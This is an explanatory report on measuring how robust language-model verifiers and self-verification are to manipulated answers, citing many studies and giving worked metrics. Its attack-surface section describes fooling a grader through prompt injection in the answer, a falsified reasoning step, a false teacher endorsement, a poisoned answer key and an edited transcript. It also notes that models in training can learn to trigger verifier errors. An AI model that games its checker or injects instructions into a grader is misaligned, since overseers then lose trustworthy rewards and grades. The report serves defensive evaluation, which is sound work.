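# Robustness of language-model self-verification to manipulated answers

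## What verifying an answer involves and where it can be attacked

A verifier is a language model that judges whether an answer to a question is correct. The model that produced the answer is the solver, and the answer, together with any reasoning given for it, is the candidate answer. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, to make a model revise its own mistakes, to grade tests and to assign rewards during training. Because the verdict usually affects these outcomes, someone may gain by changing it. Tampering means deliberately altering any part of the candidate answer, the material the verifier checks it against or the surrounding conversation in order to change the verdict.

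### The verifier as a function

In its simplest form, a verifier is a function V(q, a) that takes a question q and a candidate answer a and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses this form and has the model reason in writing before giving its verdict. Many verifiers also receive an answer key, the reference answer r, which makes the function V(q, a, r). In this reference-based verification, the verifier doesn't need to solve the question and only has to decide whether a and r are equivalent, for instance whether "1/2" matches "0.5". In reference-free verification, the verifier has no key and must rely on its own knowledge and working.

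A verifier's accuracy also depends on whose answer it is judging. In self-verification, the same model solves the problem and checks the answer, so a gap in knowledge that produced a wrong answer is still there during the check. A different model may not share that gap. Lu and colleagues tested twelve Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's solutions resembled the verifier's own.

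A verifier can check only the final answer or judge every step leading to it. A model trained to score steps is called a process reward model. Whether a verifier checks answers or steps determines what counts as correct. A solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step passes a check of the final answer but should fail a check of the steps. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, note that accepting such a solution is a mistake only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning.

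The notation so far leaves out the context. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a judging model as one that reads the item under evaluation combined with a context, which holds the instructions and sometimes the dialogue history. Adding the context gives V(q, a, r, c), where c is everything else the model reads. The model receives all four inputs as a single sequence of text, and an attacker who can write to any of them can try to change the verdict.

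### Early work

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) made trained verifiers for mathematics prominent. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a GPT-3 model, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem and the system returned the top one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. Accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew to 400, then fell. The researchers suspected that searching through more candidates turned up solutions that fooled the verifier, although nobody had designed them to do so.

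A year later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) dropped the separate verifier in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model propose an answer, then measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true, which they called P(True). For models of up to 52 billion parameters, this distinguished right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree, though the models tended to rate their own samples as plausible. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) applies the method to models that take images as well as text.

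Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, worked backwards instead. They wrote the candidate answer into the question as a known fact, hid one of the original numbers, and had the model recover it. If the candidate is wrong, the model tends to recover the wrong number. The method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on grade-school word problems from 60.8% to 65.1%.

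### Why developers use models to check answers

Choosing among candidates is the oldest of the four uses. A solver that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its fifth, and a verifier can find the good attempt without human help. The system either ranks a fixed number of candidates and picks the best, or samples until the verifier accepts one. The user sees only the answer the verifier selects, so the quality of that answer depends on the verifier.

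In self-correction, a model answers, judges its answer with a yes or a no, and revises after a no. Gu and colleagues cite Reflexion, a method in which the model turns a bare success or failure signal into written advice for its next attempt. If the model mistakenly accepts an answer, revision stops with the error still in place, and if it mistakenly rejects a good answer, it makes unnecessary changes.

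Human experts are slow and expensive graders, and older automatic measures count shared words, so they miss correct answers phrased in unfamiliar ways. A language model can grade thousands of answers a day based on their meaning. Once marks or leaderboard places depend on its grades, the people being graded have a reason to study how it grades.

The use with the longest reach is reward in training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training that rewards a model when a checker accepts its answer. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The checker may be a program that compares final answers, a set of tests that runs the model's code, or a language model. In the common version, the model writes a group of responses to one question, the checker gives each response a reward r of 1 or 0,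 and the training algorithm compares each with its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely, and the others become less likely. Suppose the model writes eight responses and the checker accepts one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted response has an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. These values don't depend on whether the accepted response is right, so training reinforces a wrong answer just as strongly as a right one if the checker accepts it.

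In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze training with a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Average reward is then the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error, so it can rise even as the probability of a correct answer falls. They also prove that the training record (the questions, responses and verdicts) has the same distribution whether or not the accepted answers include errors, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart. Detecting the errors requires auditing accepted answers against the truth.

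### When checking is easier than solving

All four uses rely on checking an answer being easier than finding one. Take the equation p × q = 8,633, where p and q are whole numbers greater than 1. Someone solving it by hand might try dividing by each prime number in order, and would succeed at the twenty-fourth, 89. Checking the candidate "89 and 97" takes one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) states that anyone with a verifier can build a solver by proposing candidates and testing each, so the difference between the two is the effort of searching.

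A model can't use calculation to check the final score of a particular basketball game in 2013. To check "98–91" from memory, it needs much the same fact that it would need to answer the question.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models produce many answers and filter them by their own verdicts, then compared accuracy before and after filtering. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 models of every size gained less than one percentage point. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from about 9% to about 26%. The rules for checking a Sudoku grid are simple, but the smaller models gained almost nothing, so an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out.

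Newer evidence complicates the factual case. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted a right score in 80% of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88%. This evidence conflicts with Song and colleagues' result less than it seems to. Verification is easier to get right by chance, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost no basketball scores. The wrong scores also came from the experimenters, whereas Song and colleagues filtered each model's own wrong answers, which are the errors it is most inclined to make. Their test is therefore closer to self-verification, though it used much older models.

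For some tasks, verifying an answer is harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of producing two networks with different structures. Copying a network and adding one link to the copy is enough, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks differ in structure can be hard.

### The places an attacker can reach

Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 24 rolls each and sells 58. The correct number of rolls left is 6 × 24 − 58 = 86, but an attacker wants the verifier to accept 96.

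| Place | What the attacker changes | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | Replaces the answer with an empty or stock phrase that the verifier tends to accept, or adds an instruction to the grader | A person submitting work; a model in training |
| Reasoning | Writes 6 × 24 = 154, so that 154 − 58 = 96 follows | A person submitting work; a model in training; anyone who handles the solution on its way to the verifier |
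| Claims around the answer | Adds that a mathematics teacher has confirmed 96 | A person submitting work; a user in a chat |
| Reference or evidence | Changes the key to 96, or plants a document that gives 96 as the answer | Someone with access to the key; the author of a poisoned document that the verifier retrieves |
| Conversation | Alters the record so that the model seems to have answered 96 already, or disputes a correct verdict | Someone who can edit the transcript; for a dispute, any user |

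Attacking the answer text takes the least access, since whoever submits an answer controls it. Researchers use the term "prompt injection" for text that a model is given as material but obeys as an instruction. Some attacks succeed with no content; Gupta and Joshi cite work in which judging models approved a response consisting of a single colon. A model can learn the same trick in training without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earned a reward.

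The altered reasoning is harder to catch than the bare answer. The last line, 154 − 58 = 96, is correct arithmetic, so a verifier that checks only whether the conclusion follows from the line above will accept it. To catch the error, the verifier has to recompute 6 × 24. Weng and colleagues' backward check would not read the planted line at all. It would work back from 96 remaining rolls to find that the baker sold 48, which contradicts the 58 given in the question. A verifier's vulnerability depends partly on how much of the candidate it reads.

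A verifier checking a subtraction can safely ignore a teacher's endorsement, because it has no bearing on the result. On a question of fact, a competent person's endorsement is real evidence, and a verifier that ignores it loses that evidence.

When the answer key is false, a verifier does worse the more faithfully it follows its instructions. It wrongly accepts 96 and wrongly rejects 86 for everyone who answers the question. An attacker can manipulate the written grading criteria in the same way. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes edits to such criteria that shifted a model's judgments on the attacker's chosen subject while its scores on standard tests stayed good. The paper also covers attackers who poison the verifier's training data, which is a separate problem because it changes the function V itself and not its inputs.

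Edits to the conversation affect self-verification most. Kadavath and colleagues remark in a footnote that their models had no way to distinguish text they had written from text a third party supplied. Chat systems now label each turn with its speaker, but a person who can rewrite the transcript can usually rewrite the labels. A model asked to check its previous answer then checks whatever answer the transcript attributes to it.

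### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Right verdict | False rejection |
| **Answer is wrong** | False acceptance | Right verdict |

The false acceptance rate, which papers often call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the verifier calls correct. The false rejection rate, or false negative rate, is the share of correct answers that the verifier calls wrong. Suppose a verifier reads 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, rejects 6 of the correct answers and accepts 10 of the wrong ones. Its false rejection rate is 6/60, or 10%, and its false acceptance rate is 10/40, or 25%. Judging a verifier requires both rates, because one that accepts every answer has a false rejection rate of 0%.

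Most tampering aims at false acceptance, though a rival or a vandal may want good answers rejected. The damage depends on how the verifier is used. When a system samples until the verifier accepts, a false rejection leads to one more attempt, while a false acceptance sends a wrong answer to the user. In grading, both errors affect someone. Gupta and Joshi conclude that in training, the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to trigger errors that depend on some feature of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A human attacker can exploit the same regularity, so a verifier that accepts few ordinary wrong answers may still be easy to fool if the ones it accepts share a feature that the attacker can copy.

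## Measuring verification on untampered answers

A robustness test begins with untampered answers because the tester measures an attack's effect as the increase in wrong answers the verifier accepts. If a verifier already accepts 70% of wrong answers before tampering, even a perfect attack can add only 30 points. If it accepts 75% after tampering, the attack has added five points. Had it started at 10%, the same final rate would be an increase of 65 points. The tester later runs the tampered versions with the same questions, prompt and model settings.

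### Error rates and verifier gain

The tester collects questions with known answers, has a solver attempt them, and asks the verifier to judge each attempt without seeing the answer key. The tester then computes the verifier's false acceptance and false rejection rates. Balanced accuracy combines the two by averaging the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A verifier that accepts everything scores 100% on the correct answers and 0% on the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Its plain accuracy would equal the solver's accuracy, which might be 90% on an easy test.

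None of these numbers shows whether the verifier is worth running. For that, Lu and colleagues propose verifier gain, which estimates the benefit of sampling answers from a solver until the verifier accepts one. It depends on the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct:

precision = s × t / (s × t + (1 − s) × f)

verifier gain = precision − s

Here s is the solver's accuracy, t is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and f is the verifier's false acceptance rate. If a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right and the verifier accepts 90% of those, it accepts 54 correct answers. The gain depends on how many of the 40 wrong answers it also accepts.

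| False acceptance rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54 | 12 | 81.8% | 21.8 points |
| 70% | 54 | 28 | 65.9% | 5.9 points |
| 90% | 54 | 36 | 60.0% | 0 |

When the false-acceptance rate is 90%, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so filtering does not improve precision. If an attacker raised the rate to 100%, precision would fall to about 57%, lower than with no verifier.

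The formula pools all questions, but a real system has to return an answer to every question, including those the solver almost never gets right. Lu and colleagues therefore compared the predicted gain with the measured improvement for all 144 pairings of twelve solvers and twelve verifiers. The two tracked each other, more closely with ten solver attempts per question than with three.

### How models judge their own answers

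The full study covers 37 open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks. Six benchmarks test mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge. The other three are Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, a logic puzzle where the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Most of the verification results come from the 21 models that developers had trained further after the initial training on text. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families.

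Self-verification produced the smallest gains, and verification across model families produced the largest. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate verifiers overall. But as solving ability rose, models accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

Some of this pattern could arise without any bias. A solver that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points from any verifier. Its errors also tend to fall on the hardest questions, where another verifier might struggle too. Comparing averages for the three kinds of pairing doesn't separate the effect of how hard an error is to catch from the effect of which model made it.

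Further training raised the average solver accuracy of the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families by 8.2% and 35.4% respectively. It also made the models more likely to accept their own wrong answers and lowered the gain from self-verification, while the gain from checking other families' answers rose. The training evidently improved their ability to verify, but the improvement didn't carry over to their own mistakes.

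Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from a separate check because they already check while solving. They searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The DeepSeek models are small Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. If a model has already removed the errors it can recognise, a second look will find few more. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of four families, and a keyword search counts every "wait", whether or not a real check followed.

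If the explanation is right, it limits what self-verification scores can predict about tampering. An error that an attacker inserts into a model's own turn hasn't been through the model's earlier checking, so the model may catch it more easily than one of its own mistakes that it already missed.

Gains were also larger on mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT than on questions that depend on recalled knowledge, which agrees with the earlier results on trivia and Sudoku. Matrix multiplication gave smaller gains because checking a product takes about as much work as computing it. Self-verification added little even on the tasks with larger gains.

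Later work with stronger models also favours outside checkers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among several models picked correct answers more often than a single-model verifier did on all seven benchmarks. The researchers also tested a panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking on answers from a Qwen3 model, and found that even these models made mistakes different enough for their agreement to be informative. But a panel benefits from having several models as well as from independence, so the result doesn't measure the effect of independence alone.

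### Preference for one's own errors

A test of whether models favour their own mistakes has to compare errors that are equally easy to accept. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, using five datasets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged its answer in a new conversation that contained the image, the question and the answer.

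On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. (The averages for the separate datasets come to about 73%.) They were also poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Balanced accuracy ranged from 52.0% to 59.7% across the datasets, barely above the 50% that a verifier gets by accepting everything. On the pathology dataset, for example, they accepted about 81% of correct answers and 74% of wrong ones.

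These rates don't carry over to other subjects. When researchers compared five models on samples of medical and general images, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on the medical ones. The errors were the models' natural mistakes, so an attacker would need to do little in this setting.

All six verifiers then judged every wrong answer from each of the six models, without being told which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgments. The statistical analysis adjusted for some verifiers accepting more answers overall and some solvers making more convincing errors. It then estimated how much more likely a verifier was to accept an error because it had made that error itself.

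All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors made by other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. The odds of acceptance are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, and the odds ratio is the odds for a model's own errors divided by the odds for other models' errors. A verifier that accepts half of the comparable errors made by others would accept about 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53.

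Models may favour their own answers whether those answers are right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues built a smaller set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers from every model. The verifiers did favour their own correct answers, but on average the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong ones. Gemma-4-E4B accounts for more than half of that average gap, and three of the six models showed no clear difference. General self-preference therefore explains part of the effect, and for some models it may explain all of it.

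The most likely further cause is that the model repeats its mistake when it checks the answer. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the question again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. Replacing the image with a similar one didn't expose the errors either. The model still accepted 66.4% of the answers it had wrongly accepted before, compared with 70.4% of those it had correctly accepted.

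*PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from newer commercial models. Radiologists view a brain scan as if facing the patient, so the patient's left side appears on the right of the image. When asked which side of a brain was abnormal, three of four leading models answered "right" for a lesion on the patient's left. Asking the same model again produced the same answer, because it misread the convention each time. Checking with a second model would also have been unreliable, since most of them made the same mistake.

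False acceptance does more damage when a system uses the verdict as feedback. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which a model answered, judged its answer, and used the judgment to answer again. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the verifier. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The researchers designed MirageCheck to prevent this.

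### Checking proofs step by step

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found with *Hard2Verify* that larger models do much better on written mathematics. They took 80 recent competition problems, most of which call for a proof, and collected solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. The solutions contained only natural errors.

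The researchers tested 29 verifiers, including the three models that had written the solutions. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct.

| Verifier | Correct steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Flawed solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 21.3% | 14.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 21.4% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 41.1% |

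GPT-5 missed about a fifth of the wrong steps but approved only 6.3% of the flawed solutions, because rejecting a single step is enough to reject a solution. Under the same rule, a single false alarm about a step causes a correct solution to be rejected. A tester should therefore measure the baseline on steps or on whole solutions, depending on which verdict the system will use.

Weaker verifiers failed by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of correct steps and 90% of wrong ones, so an attacker who wanted it to accept a faulty step would rarely need to disguise the error.

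The results for models checking their own and others' solutions are less clear-cut than the medical results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also missed a larger share of the errors in its own solutions than in either other model's. However, GPT-5 also missed the largest share in Gemini's solutions, which suggests that Gemini's errors were hard to spot. All three verifiers, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, caught a larger share of the errors in Claude's solutions than in the other models'.

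These results don't rule out a model's preference for its own errors, because they compare raw rates for three models without Jin and colleagues' adjustment for how convincing each solver's errors are. Measuring the preference requires testing several solvers and several verifiers in every combination.

On most problems, each of the three models classified a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved all its own steps would score the same on both measures, so these models were catching some of their errors.

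### Results from 2026 models

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had newer models judge 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had graded each proof and located its errors. The researchers also compared each verifier's explanation with the experts' analysis to check whether the verifier had rejected a flawed proof for the right reason.

| Verifier | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
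|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 21.1% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but in about a quarter of those rejections its explanation didn't match the experts' analysis closely enough. If a verifier rejects a proof for the wrong reason, such as a harmless oddity, an attacker can remove the oddity and leave the real error in place.

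Models that wrote better proofs also tended to be better at rejecting flawed ones. On 31 doctoral-level problems used for both tasks, the rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The study doesn't separate a model's own proofs from those of others, so it doesn't contradict the finding that strong solvers overlook their own errors. The proofs were harder to judge than average because the researchers selected ones on which an automatic verifier gave inconsistent verdicts.

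The choice of material can change the apparent quality of a verifier considerably. The rates in the table give Gemini 3.1 Pro a balanced accuracy of 71.5%. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, measured 87.7% for the same model, at a low reasoning setting, on three collections of olympiad proofs. (Readers comparing the papers should note that Naik and colleagues call the acceptance of a flawed proof a "false negative".)

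Their results also show how strongly a baseline depends on the prompt. Under strict instructions to grade step by step, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3%, mainly because it rejected more correct proofs. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that some models' self-verification results also changed with the wording of the prompt. If a tester changes the prompt between the untampered and tampered runs, the effect of the new wording may be mistaken for the effect of an attack.

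Random variation can mislead in the same way. Naik and colleagues gave each verifier every unaltered proof three times, and on one collection Qwen3.5-35B returned the same verdict all three times for only 76.8% of proofs. Running the untampered test several times shows how many verdicts change by chance, and only changes beyond that number count as evidence of an attack.

A verifier can also have a low false acceptance rate because it rejects too many answers. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on the related task of writing programs that check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. In one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs would have seemed perfectly robust in a test that used only attacks, because they accepted none of them, but they also accepted only 23.0%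 of the valid solutions.

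## Building a tampered test set and scoring it

To find out whether a false endorsement misleads a verifier, a tester needs two sets of answers that differ only in the endorsement. Suppose the tester has 400 answers to arithmetic word problems, 200 correct and 200 wrong, and one of the wrong ones is the baker's 96 rolls. The tester copies every answer and adds to each copy a sentence claiming that a mathematics teacher has confirmed it. The steps are the same for other kinds of tampering.

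### Fixing the questions, labels and candidates

The first step is to get the true labels right, because a mislabelled answer makes a correct verdict look wrong. Established tests contain such mistakes. *VerifierBench* ran each source benchmark's checking program on every test case and investigated any decision that differed from the expected label. It discarded 45 of 267 tasks, 35 of them because one benchmark's program counted skipped tests as passes.

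The tester then freezes the candidate answers so that the solver doesn't write new ones for the tampered run. If it did, the verdicts might change only because the new answers were easier or harder to judge. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* by using recordings of AI agents at work. They showed each verifier two records of the same run, one full and one with some details hidden, and kept the label and instructions the same.

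### Setting the attacker's limits

Next, the tester writes down what the attacker can edit, what they know and how many attempts they get. In the example, the attacker can add one sentence after the answer but can't change the working, doesn't know the verifier's prompt, and has one attempt per answer. With ten attempts, the same attacker would probably succeed more often against the same verifier, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing these limits.

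Choosing the most effective edits similarly raises the rate. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, preferentially includes altered items that have already fooled several models, so its results reflect unusually effective edits and can't be compared directly with results from a random sample.

### Making the copies and checking their labels

The endorsement goes on all 400 answers, including the correct ones, and should leave every label unchanged. Other tests need edits that change the label. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses both kinds of edit. It turns good responses into bad ones, which should change the verdict, and alters layout, wording or length, which should not. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) pairs each of 332 correct programs with a broken copy and a rewritten copy that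 still works. A verifier that treats any change as an error will reject both copies, and one that largely ignores the code will accept both.

Edits can also change the correct answer by accident. If a tool rewords the baker's problem and changes "sells 58" to "sells 48", 96 becomes the right answer, and a verifier is correct to accept it. A program can check rewordings by comparing the numbers and symbols before and after. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) reports that 96.4% of 2,976 reworded inputs kept all of them, while the rest differed only in formatting. The researchers also read 100 pairs, because a misplaced "not" would pass the automatic check.

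Another method is to have other models solve the altered question. For most kinds of alteration, *DecisionRobust* keeps an item only if two outside models both reach the original answer without seeing the answer key. This also removes questions that are too hard for the outside models. When the tampering affects evidence, the tester has to check every document the verifier will read. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) requires all the rewritten passages to support the new claim and none to support the old one.

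Automatic checking can discard many good edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compared two model checkers with human readers on 529 pairs of original and edited reviews. The checkers removed 84% of the failed edits but also half of the good ones. If the discarded edits were subtler than the ones kept, the finished test would be too easy, so the tester should read a sample of the discarded edits too.

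### Running the test and calculating the rates

The verifier judges both sets with the same prompt and settings, preferably several times, because some verdicts change by chance. Sheshanarayana and Goli retested cases that a verifier had judged correctly with the full record but failed with a reduced one, using the same reduced record again. The second attempt reversed between 22.5% and 33.1% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, even with the temperature set to 0, which is supposed to minimise random variation.

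In the example, the results are:

| | Untampered | Tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 200 | 20 | 90 |
| Correct answers accepted, out of 200 | 180 | 120 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.575 |

The attack success rate is the share of tampered wrong answers that the verifier accepts, here 90/200, or 45%. This overstates the effect of the endorsement, because some of those answers passed without it. Of the 180 wrong answers that the verifier rejected without the endorsement, 74 pass with it, so the flip rate is 74/180, or 41%. Of the 20 it originally accepted, 16 still pass. The false acceptance rate rises by 35 percentage points, from 10% to 45%.

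Papers don't use these names consistently. *TrustDABench* (2026), which tests data analysis, calculates its "attack success rate" only from questions the model first answered correctly, so that rate is what this report calls a flip rate. Readers therefore need to check the denominator of each percentage.

Balanced accuracy after tampering is (120/200 + 110/200)/2 = 0.575, since the verifier still rejects 110 wrong answers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, explain what such a fall means for anyone who uses the verifier to compare solvers:

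measured difference = (share of correct answers accepted − false acceptance rate) × true difference

If one solver is truly 20 points more accurate than another, the verifier measures a difference of 0.80 × 20 = 16 points on untampered answers. If both solvers' answers carry the endorsement, the measured difference shrinks to 0.15 × 20 = 3 points, which a small test could easily miss. This calculation assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same for both solvers.

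### Adding a margin of error

With only 180 answers behind it, the flip rate of 41% has a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 48% (using the Wilson method, which suits proportions from modest samples). For the rise in false acceptance, the tester can use the fact that each answer appears twice. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error for paired results, which works equally well for two versions of the same answer:

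standard error = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n ]

Here dᵢ is +1 if the verifier newly accepts answer i, −1 if it newly rejects it, and 0 if the verdict stays the same. d̄ is the average of these values, and n is the number of answers. With 74 values of +1, 4 of −1 and 122 of 0, the average is 0.35 and the standard error is about 0.037. The rise is therefore 35 points, plus or minus about 7.

The formula assumes the 200 answers are independent. If they came from only 40 questions, the true uncertainty would probably be larger, and the tester would need a version of the formula that groups answers by question. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that simple intervals like this one are unreliable below a few hundred items and recommends a paired Bayesian method.

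A tester who tries many kinds of tampering and reports only the most effective one needs to correct for the number of attempts. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Why the test needs correct answers

A verifier that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the test set must include correct answers to detect this failure. Some real verifiers have a milder form of the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), a Qwen judge flagged 87.1% of items with planted errors and 53.3% of sound ones.

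One correct answer per question may not be enough, because a verifier can learn to accept only the standard solution. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested this with simple equations. The usual way to solve 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 is to subtract 2x from both sides. Their unusual version doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10 and reaches the same answer, x = −6. Other unusual methods included squaring both sides. Because squaring can introduce false solutions, those worked solutions also checked each result in the original equation.

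The test set contained solutions that were valid throughout, solutions with an error that led to a wrong answer, and solutions with an invalid step but the right final answer. There were 360 solutions of each type in the usual form and another 360 in unusual forms. A program using exact arithmetic labelled every step, so there was no doubt about which steps were valid. Three open models then judged whether all the steps in a solution were valid.

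| Verifier | Valid usual solutions rejected | Valid unusual solutions rejected | Flawed unusual solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 75.6% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% | 29.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% | 12.2% |

Phi-4-Reasoning's balanced accuracy fell from about 95% on the usual solutions to 51% on the unusual ones, barely better than guessing, yet a test made up only of flawed solutions would rank it as the most robust of the three models. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that the models often mistake an unfamiliar step for an error. Someone could exploit this to get good work rejected by rewriting it in a valid but roundabout way. The study covers only small models and one kind of equation, so it doesn't show how often larger models make the same mistake.

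### Planting errors to obtain labels

Few subjects have a program that can label every step, and expert labels are expensive. Mutation testing, a method from software engineering, avoids the need for either by planting a known error in correct work. The tester then knows that the altered copy is wrong and where the error is.

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, 2026) used the method on explanations of security flaws in computer code. Free prose is hard to alter precisely, so they had a model fill in a structured record of the variables, the operations on them, the resulting changes of state and the final verdict. A program then made one of 13 kinds of change, such as deleting a step or reversing the verdict. This produced 2,768 altered records without human labelling. Some of the original records already contained errors, which the researchers excluded from the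 scoring.

VERA's developers measured how often a judge flagged the planted error, and how often it raised a false alarm by making the same objection to records with a different kind of planted error. One kind of error made the reasoning depend on code that could never run. Across five classes of security flaw, GPT-4.1 caught 20% to 35% of these errors with no false alarms. Mistral Large caught all of them, but its false alarm rate was 15% to 22%. VERA, which relies mainly on fixed program checks, caught 44% to 91% with no false alarms.

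Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. To check the resemblance, Hu and colleagues had three models list the errors in 3,000 unaltered records. Of the 324 kinds of error the models named, 313 fitted VERA's categories. This is good evidence that the kinds of error planted also occur naturally, although a list written by models will leave out errors that models fail to notice.

A model can also achieve a high detection rate by reporting too many problems. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) planted defects in software design diagrams. GPT-5-mini detected 86.6% of them and GPT-5.3-Codex detected 87.1%. On unaltered diagrams, however, only 35.5% of the problems GPT-5-mini reported were real, compared with 63.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

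### Common mistakes and their signs

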